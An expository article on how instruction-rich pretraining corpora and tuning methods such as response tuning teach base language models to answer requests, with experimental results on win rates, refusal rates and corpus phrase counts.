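# Instruction-rich pretraining corpora and the response habits they teach language models

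## How a text predictor comes to answer questions

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and usually then tune it on example conversations so that it behaves as an assistant. An instruction-rich corpus is a pretraining collection in which developers have deliberately raised the share of requests followed by answers. A model pretrained on such a corpus often answers questions before any tuning. The corpus may also have a drawback, because text in which every question gets a fluent answer contains few examples of people admitting ignorance.

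### Next-token training

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

During training, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

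Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the corpus and is followed by an answer in a fraction q of cases. If a model gives an answer probability p, its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. An ideal predictor therefore answers the prompt as often as an answer follows it in the corpus. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true or useful to a reader.

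### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. A request typed into it is the opening of a document to be continued. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction because the first line could come from a list of forum titles or search phrases, where the next line is another request. Pretraining also counts the loss on every token, including those in questions, so the model gets practice at writing requests as well as answering them.

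Fortune (2022) reported that when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling to software developers, might well begin writing similar phrases instead of explaining it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

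Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that making a model larger does not in itself fix the problem. OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations and human rankings of replies. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reports that its labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI inferred from this that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The small amount of compute and data is only indirect evidence for that, but the idea has guided much later work.

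Hewitt and colleagues measured the gap between base and instruction-tuned models using AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model picks the better of two replies. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base version of OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, won 4.7% against its tuned version.

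### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual two-part account. Pretraining starts from random parameters and produces a base model. Post-training then uses further data to elicit particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, divide post-training into stages. In instruction tuning, each example is an instruction with a target response, set in a chat template. The template is a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model still predicts the next token, but the loss counts only the response tokens. Preference tuning comes next and uses examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Some developers also use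 reinforcement learning, for instance with a reward for correct final answers.

Mid-training comes between these stages. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) reports hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Its working definition is a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning that mixes general text with more specialised material, often including text in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) adds that the stage keeps the next-token objective of pretraining.

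The size and content of the mid-training stage vary from model to model. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Nemotron-4 with 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 1 trillion of mid-training. The same survey reports that Yi-Lightning used 12.5% of its tokens in a last stage that included an early form of instruction tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes mid-training data that consist of public post-training and reasoning corpora, already formatted in the model's own chat template.

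All this has made "base model" an imprecise term. Chan and colleagues count mid-training as part of pretraining, describe its text as unlabelled, and assume that chat markers appear nowhere in pretraining data. That last assumption is false for a model built like EngGPT2. We need to know which documents a "base" model was trained on before we can conclude anything from its polite answers to questions.

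### Where a corpus gets its questions and answers

Ordinary web text already contains questions followed by answers. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort web pages by format and applied them to a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Question-and-answer forums made up 0.8% of the tokens and FAQ pages 0.4%, or about 2.4 billion tokens together. Comment sections and general discussion forums, where replies may not answer a question, made up 8.3%, and tutorials 3.6%. The classifiers gave each page one label, for its main format, so the question-and-answer shares leave out questions asked and answered within a blog post.

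FAQ pages in particular are plentiful and repetitive. For *MFAQ*, De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) searched Common Crawl for the tag that web developers use to mark such pages, and collected 155 million question-answer pairs from 24 million pages. After they removed near-duplicates, about 6 million pairs from 1 million pages remained. Travel sites, for example, repeat the same question about an airport shuttle for one hotel after another. Not all the answers are confident, though. A US government page on COVID-19 vaccines states that it is not known how long protection lasts.

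Exam papers and textbooks contain many questions close together, but an exam paper may include no answers, and a textbook may include a wrong one on purpose. Chan and colleagues found two textbook passages with deliberately wrong answers in a pretraining corpus for the OLMo models. One demonstrates a common mistake with supply and demand, and the other shows an incorrect solution to a Bayesian inference problem.

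Developers make the remaining kinds of text deliberately. They rephrase items from task datasets, such as those for reading comprehension or sentiment analysis, as instructions with responses. They have a language model write questions and answers about existing web pages, as Cheng, Gu and colleagues did on a large scale in *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024). They also use whole dialogues written by models, which can affect a corpus even when it contains none of them. For example, DCLM-fasttext, a popular quality filter, keeps web pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Wettig and colleagues found that it raised the share of question-and-answer forums in their corpus from 0.8% to 2.6%, and that of FAQ pages from 0.4% to 0.9%. A developer who used the filter only to get cleaner text would therefore also get a more instruction-rich corpus.

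### From GPT-2 to instruction tuning

The idea that raw text contains lessons in particular tasks predates AI assistants. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. OpenAI described these pages as containing "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". Radford and colleagues gave examples from the corpus in which a writer quotes some French and then translates it into English.

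"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" argues that a model can learn tasks by predicting text. A task can be written as a single sequence, such as an instruction, a document, a question and an answer. Supervised training on that task uses the same loss as language modelling, but counts it only on the answer tokens. A model that predicts the entire sequence as well as possible must therefore also predict the answer as well as possible, without being told which part is the answer. This argument concerns an ideal optimum. In the paper's preliminary experiments, learning was much slower than with explicit supervision, and the paper concedes that it is a large step from this tidy setting to language on the web.

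"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on tasks for which it had received no specific training. Given a document, a conversation about it and a final "A:", the model scored 55 on a reading-comprehension test on which people score 89. That matched or beat three of four systems trained on the test's roughly 127,000 examples. Adding "TL;DR:" after a news article prompted the model to summarize it, and leaving the cue out lowered the average score by 6.4 points. Even with the cue, the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

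In 2021 two projects, FLAN and T0, returned to explicit supervision. Both fine-tuned pretrained models on many existing language tasks phrased as natural-language instructions. Cheng and colleagues credit this line of work with much better generalisation across tasks, but OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to both, and OpenAI concluded that academic tasks poorly represent what customers ask for. According to Hewitt and colleagues, dataset builders shifted to the goals of actual users after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. By 2024 Hewitt and colleagues were describing instruction tuning during pretraining as "becoming common".

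### A corpus as a mixture of document types

One piece of arithmetic connects the corpus to the behaviour. Sort all documents into types that do not overlap. The chance that an answer follows a prompt is then a sum over the types:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(answer | type, prompt)

The first factor in each term is the probability that the prompt comes from that type of document. The second is how often documents of that type go on to answer it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a request for a tiramisu recipe occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and an answer follows in 100 of those cases.

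| Type of document | Times the request occurs | Times an answer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer threads | 100 | 80 |
| Blogs and comment sections | 400 | 20 |
| Lists of requests or titles | 500 | 0 |
| All documents | 1,000 | 100 |

The sum is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.10, so an ideal predictor trained on this corpus answers one time in ten.

Adding 2,700 copies of the request, each with an answer, to the original 1,000 creates a new document type that makes up 73% of the 3,700 occurrences. The request is still answered in 10% of the original documents, but these now make up only 27% of the total. The chance of an answer becomes 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.10, or about 76%.

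Changing the prompt can also make an answer more likely, without any change to the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains 100 answered requests and 900 unanswered ones, and the cue "Answer:" follows 60% of the answered requests and 1% of the others, such as worksheets with a blank space. The cue then appears in 60 answered cases and 9 unanswered ones, so a prompt that ends with it has a 60 in 69 chance of getting an answer, or about 87%. The model is unchanged, but the cue rules out most of the documents in which no answer follows. GPT-2's "A:" and "TL;DR:" plausibly worked this way, and a chat template is a similar cue that developers create for this purpose.

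Tuning can also teach a text predictor to answer questions, since it changes the model's parameters directly. Hewitt and colleagues obtained instruction following even with response tuning, which trains on responses with the instructions removed.

The way a program picks tokens can also make a gradual change in probability look like a sudden change in behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues decode greedily, which means always taking the most likely next token. If an answer had a probability of 10% and another request were much more likely, greedy decoding would never produce the answer. At 76%, it would normally produce the answer every time.

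The sum is exact for a corpus, whatever document types one chooses, but not necessarily for a network trained on it. The network stores no table of document types, and most prompts that users type don't occur in its training data, so it has to generalise from similar requests. Only experiments can show whether thousands of answered cooking questions also make the network more likely to answer one about tax law.

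### Format, compliance and correctness

The word "answered" in the illustration covers three criteria, and a reply can meet some without meeting the others. It may have the format of an answer, which means it addresses the user and stops when it is done. It may comply with the request by doing what the user asked. And it may be correct. A neat carrot cake recipe given in response to the tiramisu request has the format but does not comply. A tiramisu recipe that says to bake the mascarpone for an hour complies but is wrong.

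Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on factual questions, first showing it a few sample questions with short answers to establish the style. Asked who appoints the chair of the US Federal Reserve, the model answered "Janet Yellen", with a probability of 51.5%. The answer fit a "who" question and named someone from the right institution, but it was false. The model answered 4.1% of the questions correctly overall, and 8 of its 30 most confident answers were wrong. Its probabilities were still informative, since it was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. A user who sees only the short answer cannot see these probabilities, and whether a model expresses doubt in words depends in part on whether the replies in its training text do.

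Chan and colleagues use this gap to argue more generally that pretraining optimises for plausible text, so a base model's right answers are by-products and its wrong ones need not be failed attempts at right ones. One could reply that plausible and correct answers nearly coincide in a carefully chosen corpus, where most answers are correct. Chan and colleagues respond that some good textbooks follow "Question" and "Answer" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, so a base model may do the same. Their point about the training objective is right, but its practical importance depends on how common such passages are, because a rare document type contributes little to that objective. Two extracts from a huge corpus are little evidence of how common they are.

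They trust instruction tuning more, since every response is supposed to fulfil its instruction, and they consider correctness a fair test of a tuned model. This holds only to the extent that the responses are correct. The loss in instruction tuning still rewards resemblance to the given response, whether that response is accurate or a fluent error.

Evaluations differ in how much they measure format, compliance and correctness. A win rate from a model judge depends strongly on format and compliance, but reflects correctness only when the judge notices mistakes. A multiple-choice benchmark measures correctness and may require only comparing the probabilities of a few options, so a base model can score well on it and still respond to a request for a recipe with another request.

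## Tuning experiments that show what pretraining already taught

An assistant's habit of answering could come from pretraining, tuning or both. Ordinary instruction tuning cannot separate these sources, because every training example pairs an instruction with its response. In 2024 two research groups separated them by tuning models on data without this pairing. If a model tuned this way still gives fitting responses, it probably learned to match responses to instructions during pretraining.

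### A thousand examples, or a prompt

The experiments followed earlier evidence that a base model needs very little tuning. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The LIMA team took some of its 1,000 prompts and responses from community question-and-answer forums and wrote the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Models tuned on this set followed instructions well.

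*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used no tuning. Its method, URIAL, places the same text before every user's question, including a few sample questions with good answers. This considerably narrowed the gap between base models and their tuned versions. The paper also compared the two token by token. According to Hewitt and colleagues' summary, the tuned model's token was also the base model's top choice at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%.

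The base model's agreement with the tuned model is less impressive than it looks, because at each position the base model is given the tuned model's reply so far, and continuing a reply that has begun well is ordinary text prediction. Hewitt and colleagues add that even a small number of changes can be complex. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which moves to change and how.

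LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt both pair instructions with responses. In principle, a model could learn to match responses to instructions from even these few examples.

### Training on responses alone

Response tuning removes the instructions. For k training examples, the losses of the two methods are:

Instruction tuning: −(1/k) × Σ log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Response tuning: −(1/k) × Σ log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

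Both methods compute the loss only on the responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) confirms that this is the most common practice in instruction tuning. The methods differ only in the text that comes before a response. In response tuning, the chat template is blank where the instruction would normally go, so the model might train on a tiramisu recipe, for example, without seeing a request for one. Users' instructions fill that blank only after training.

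Hewitt and colleagues applied response tuning to Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, using the 1,030 training examples in their copy of LIMA. They trained all the parameters, used a separate set of 56 instructions to choose the number of passes through the data, and repeated each training run five times. They also instruction-tuned the same base models on the same examples. They then used the AlpacaEval judge to compare replies from the response-tuned and instruction-tuned models, correcting for its bias toward long ones.

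The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, and the response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%. The untuned models won less than 5%. Training on the instructions still helped, but most of the improvement came without them. In a web explainer by Hewitt and colleagues, Hewitt writes that he had expected the model to produce nonsense. He ran the experiment as an extreme case of poor instructions, to confirm that it would fail.

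Response tuning may still leak instructions, because a response can reveal the instruction it answers. An answer that opens with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets" practically contains the question. GPT-4 found 99 such openings among the 1,030 responses, and Hewitt and colleagues had it rewrite them without the restatement. They then repeated both response tuning and instruction tuning on OLMo-7B. Response tuning still won 43.3% of the comparisons, although the results varied more between runs. The rewrites changed only the openings, and the rest of an answer usually still makes its subject obvious.

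### Ranking a fitting response above a random one

A model may already assign the right response a higher probability than other responses, yet almost never answer because something else, such as another request, is much more likely than any of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe a base model gives a 2% probability to a tiramisu recipe, 0.2% to a carrot cake recipe and 97.8% to further requests. If the weight of every assistant-style reply is multiplied by 1,000, whatever the prompt, and the total is rescaled to 100%, the tiramisu recipe rises to 87%, the carrot cake recipe rises to 9%, and further requests fall to 4%. The multiplier contains no information about tiramisu, so the tiramisu recipe is the more likely reply only because the base model already gave it a higher probability than the carrot cake recipe. Tuning only has to make replies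 in general more likely.

Hewitt and colleagues tested for that preference. They took two instructions with their responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 such pairs, and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would succeed half the time. The base Llama-2-7B passed in 80.4% of cases and its instruction-tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning had not improved the preference in either model.

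Ranking the right response above a wrong one is easier than following an instruction. In ordinary documents a recipe rarely follows a question about tax law, so a model could often pass the test by matching subjects. A harder version would ask for a tiramisu recipe and have the model choose between the recipe and a history of the dessert. Response length probably lowers the scores, though, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a short wrong response can get a higher probability than a long right one. The result fits the multiplication account well, but on its own it shows only that base models recognise text relevant to an instruction, whether or not the text complies with it.

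### Tuning on one narrow task

Response tuning still exposes a model to good responses on a wide range of subjects. To remove that variety, Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the same models on one task at a time, with the inputs included, and then gave them general instructions. One might expect a model trained only on poems to answer every instruction with a poem, or to break down.

| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
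|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The comparison is again with the same base model tuned on LIMA. Narrow tuning on every task except chess produced a model that gave at least somewhat sensible answers to general requests. The maths-tuned models wrote in the style of school maths solutions when the instruction closely resembled a school maths problem. For most other instructions they wrote normal prose, but often ended with the row of hashes and the number that ended every training solution. The recipe-tuned model began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients, but the rest was somewhat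 coherent.

The experiment shows that a few hundred examples of one kind of input-output pairing can bring out many others. It does not show that pairing is unnecessary, because the tuning data still pair inputs with outputs. The mixture of document types described earlier may explain the result, since maths tuning may make the model treat any prompt as coming from the kind of document in which an answer follows. Tuning did not teach the model how to answer the other prompts, so that ability must come from pretraining.

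Chess is the exception. The chess-tuned models replied to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because most games start with one of a very few moves, so training can make the first tokens nearly certain regardless of the prompt. The prompts in the chess data are also pairs of player ratings, which barely resemble requests, and training on them may never have made question-and-answer documents more likely.

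A better win rate did not mean the answers were true. In the replies about US states, two single-task models made up the origins of state names. One traced Kentucky to a Colonel James Kent, and the other traced Arizona to an "Arizona River".

### Three rules in place of training

So many kinds of tuning brought out answers that Hewitt and colleagues suspected the necessary change was simple. To test this they wrote the change by hand. Their adapter is a small program that scores every possible next token w, given the text x so far. They turned the scores into probabilities and multiplied them by the base model's:

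p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the products so that they sum to 1. A score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ before the rescaling.

One rule favours stopping by adding to the score of the token that ends a reply. The amount added rises steadily from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens. After 50 tokens it is 3, which makes stopping about 20 times likelier. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token the reply has already used, which cuts that token's weight to about 22%. The third rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the reply. It suppresses pieces of the chat template, which base models tend to repeat, and words such as "I" and "should". It slightly favours list and heading symbols, line breaks and the exclamation mark.

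None of these rules depends on the instruction. With all three, the untuned Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4% with no rules and about the same as the best single-task tuning. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed token scores.

The replies were of modest quality. Hewitt and colleagues show three that they did not select for quality, and judge only one, about the rules of kickball, to be really good. They chose the scores by trial and error on their validation instructions, so the adapter includes some human knowledge of what assistants sound like. The adapter proves that a simple change can be enough, but not that tuning makes the same change, and Hewitt and colleagues write in their explainer that it probably doesn't.

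Hewitt and colleagues penalized "I" because the base model often produced "I don't know" or hedged unnecessarily. They regarded such refusals as errors, and for ordinary requests they usually are. But the penalty applies to every prompt, including questions the model cannot answer. A win rate on general instructions rises when a model stops declining, but it doesn't directly measure how many of the new answers are false.

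### A replication with human raters

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning at about the same time as Hewitt's group, on newer models and more data. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The responses came from LIMA, the human-written Dolly (15,000 pairs), and a cleaned version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses. Their training examples omitted even the marker that opens the user's turn, which Hewitt's group had kept.

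Three undergraduates at an English-language university rated replies to 805 instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The table gives the percentage they rated not acceptable, with instruction tuning first and response tuning second in each pair.

| Model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% / 2% | 3% / 13% | 7% / 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 1% / 5% | 3% / 16% | 5% / 8% |
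| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 11% | 3% / 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 8% / 13% | 7% / 18% | 14% / 17% |

Response tuning removed most of the failures in all twelve cases, but instruction tuning always removed more, with the widest gap on Dolly. The larger Gemma model also gave acceptable replies more often than the smaller one, averaging 90% against 84% over the three datasets. An and colleagues suggest that larger models with more pretraining acquire more of the ability. Gemma-2-9B was also trained on more data, 8 trillion tokens against 2 trillion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of data.

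Leaving instructions out of the tuning data mattered most when a request contained several exact requirements. InFoBench splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and measures the proportion a reply meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of these requirements after instruction tuning on Alpaca and 69% after response tuning on the same data. One prompt asked for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model supplied questions and keywords, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

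Without tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36% on this test. Response tuning therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untuned model and the instruction-tuned one, and between 83% and 90% of the gap for the other three models. Pairing instructions with responses appears to teach models to attend closely to details in the prompt, more than it teaches the basic habit of addressing the prompt.

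### Refusals, response-only prompts and news text

If a response-tuned model takes account of the instruction, it should be able to tell when a particular response is appropriate. An and colleagues tested this by mixing 100, 200 or 500 refusals of dangerous requests into sets of 1,000 ordinary responses. The refusals explained the policy behind them, but the model never saw the requests. The researchers then measured how often the model refused dangerous requests from four test sets, and how often it wrongly refused harmless requests with similar wording.

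When tuned on LIMA responses and 500 refusals, without the matching instructions, Gemma-2-9B refused 72% of dangerous requests, compared with 24% when no refusals were added. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose much less, from 14% to 20%, so the model had largely learned when to refuse, even though its tuning data contained only responses. Instruction tuning on the same responses paired with their instructions raised the refusal rate for dangerous requests to 80%.

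Results for the other models were more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% of dangerous requests after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning, but response tuning also left it refusing more harmless requests, 29% compared with 13%. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused only 41% of dangerous requests after response tuning, compared with 69% after instruction tuning. With Alpaca responses, Mistral's gap was wider, at 49% compared with 89%. An and colleagues' summary, that refusal rates approach those of instruction tuning, fits the better cases. How reliably a model can match replies to requests without paired examples evidently depends on the model and on the rest of the tuning data.

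An and colleagues also repeated the experiment with prompting instead of tuning. URIAL's prompt contains four questions with answers, one of them a refusal. When they deleted the questions and kept the answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B performed about as well as with the full prompt. Both versions did much better than a bare template with headings for the query and the answer. Although the shortened prompt had no examples of questions paired with answers, it still explained that users put queries under one heading and that a helpful, honest assistant answers under another.

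In another test, An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B using 1,000 excerpts from news articles as the responses. GPT-4o had first rewritten the excerpts in a friendly, conversational assistant's tone, but they did not answer any questions. The tuned model still gave brief, suitable answers to questions such as how bees make honey. GPT-4 rated its replies to 800 instructions at 3.24 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 after response tuning on LIMA. This suggests that the training text need not contain answers to questions, as long as it sounds like an assistant. The test does not show whether raw news would have the same effect.

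### What the results leave open

These experiments indicate that much of the matching ability comes from pretraining. They provide less evidence about which part of pretraining produced it, because neither group varied the pretraining corpus.

Meta did not disclose Llama-2's pretraining data, so Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that it included deliberately added instruction data. They therefore also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately added such data, and found similar results. An and colleagues also repeated their main test on an OLMo-7B model, and response tuning won 37% of comparisons against instruction tuning. These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on deliberate instruction tuning during pretraining, but they do not show that the effect would occur after pretraining on a corpus with no questions and answers. An and colleagues suggest that models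 may learn the pattern from ordinary threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

An and colleagues argue that the pretraining data for their other models probably contained little text in their chat template, because the base models rarely answered. This is weak evidence about instruction data more broadly, because such data may use another template and greedy decoding can hide a pattern a model has learned.

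The chat template could also have contributed. Its markers name a user and an assistant, and the pretraining data may have included transcripts where the assistant answers. Hewitt and colleagues replaced these words with the letters A and B and retrained Llama-2-7B in both ways. Response tuning had a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 43.3% under the original markers. The meaning of the words may help a little, but it cannot explain the rise from 2.4%.

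Finally, human raters and model judges assessed whether people or models would want the reply. An and colleagues' guidelines asked raters to look for relevant, helpful and clear responses, but not to check facts. GPT-4 did rate factuality separately, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.64 without tuning to 4.18 after response tuning on Alpaca. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same model fell from 63.4% to 56.9%, so the tuning had evidently not added knowledge. A factuality rating can rise simply because the model has started to answer, since a reply that never addresses the question contains few correct facts for a judge to credit.

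### Later tests of the same idea

The 2024 experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and they lacked a useful control: a network with no pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply one. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

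C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ.

A program here may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to parameters, all of which count towards its length in bits. No method can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers try many programs and report the length of the shortest one they find at each score, which is an upper limit on the minimum.

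One task was IFEval, which tests instruction following with requirements that a computer can check. With the same tuning methods, Olmo3-7B, a later model in the OLMo family, scored at best 26.6% when tuning started from random parameters and 68.5% when it started from pretrained ones. The model without pretraining presumably scored above zero because a model can meet some requirements, such as avoiding commas, without understanding the request. The response-tuning results would lead one to expect the large gain from pretraining.

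Reaching the best score with the pretrained Olmo3-7B took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is far smaller than the terabytes of pretraining data but larger than a short prompt. After post-training, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, hardly changed the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining makes possible. Post-training also raised the best IFEval score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 49.6% to 70.5%. But both models had seen training data for the test during post-training, which could account for part of these effects.

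A base model's low score on maths problems can be largely due to format. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths problems when given no help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which is too little information to teach a network arithmetic, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

A change of style can bring out only so much, though. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama-3-8B tuned on LIMA with versions tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific versions did far better on school maths and multi-step reasoning questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the highest scores on some tasks may require a great deal of information, so the hypothesis should specify a target. This saves the hypothesis by making it a matter of degree. A base model needs very little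 information to start addressing the user, but may need considerably more to do its best mathematics.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models keep track of things as a story changes them. Instruction tuning raised the scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points on open-ended questions. It brought no such gain on an implicit version of the test, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Instruction tuning seems to have helped the models express an ability they already had. The results also show that a question-and-answer test can badly underestimate a base model.

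An informal LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, tried an even smaller intervention on Qwen3-4B-Base. It left the model's parameters unchanged and trained steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity at each layer. The vectors had between 92,000 and 276,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model's 4 billion. With them the model followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant, though it often failed to end its turn. The result is suggestive at best, because another language model scored the replies on only 25 tasks. The training data also included the user's turns, so training the vectors could have taught some of the matching of replies to requests. The post did not compare base models trained on different corpora. A recent base model may have been trained on many conversations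 with AI assistants, which would make the assistant's role much easier to evoke.

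## What web corpora contain and what untuned models do

The tuning experiments did not show which pretraining documents teach a model to answer. Researchers have looked for the source by counting patterns in open corpora and by studying how base models behave. Their findings seem to conflict. Several base models refuse harmful requests much as a tuned assistant does, but a base model whose training data probably included chatbot transcripts almost never spoke as an AI until its developers tuned it.

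### Repeated patterns in ordinary text

Question-and-answer forums and FAQ pages made up only about 1.2% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, but other text may teach a related skill. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. They suspected that this ability comes from parallel structures, pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. One passage in their paper contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A reader who has seen the first phrase can guess that the second will end with a year.

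To find such pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrases and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later phrase:

strength = log p(last token | start of phrase), after the step − log p(last token | start of phrase), before the step

A high value suggests that the phrases work like two examples of the same task. Chen and colleagues replaced the last token in each of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random one, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. For comparison, they also damaged the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

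Damaging the parallel structures cut the models' accuracy on tasks taught by examples in the prompt by 51% on average, while random damage cut it by about 2%. In the largest model (1.6 billion parameters), accuracy fell from 38.7 to 24.0 points above guessing. Accuracy still fell by 38% when the researchers left repeated phrases intact, so word-for-word repetition does not fully explain the drop. When they fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, the two kinds of damage led to almost the same accuracy. Damaging the parallel structures therefore mainly reduced the models' ability to work out a task from the prompt, and they could still learn the task through fine-tuning.

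An FAQ page is a long run of parallel structures, so this result helps explain why a base model can answer a new question after a few sample questions with answers. It is weaker evidence about how a model handles a single request with no examples before it. The test tasks were also simple, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a phrase. Because the models had already been pretrained, the random tokens made them unlearn a pattern, which may differ from never having seen it.

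### Text by chatbots and about them

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people began posting chatbot replies on the web, where developers collect pretraining text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted typical assistant phrases in two open pretraining corpora and in a collection of dialogues for instruction tuning. The two corpora are the Pile, which dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, and the newer Dolma v1.7. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

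| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Tuning dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 |

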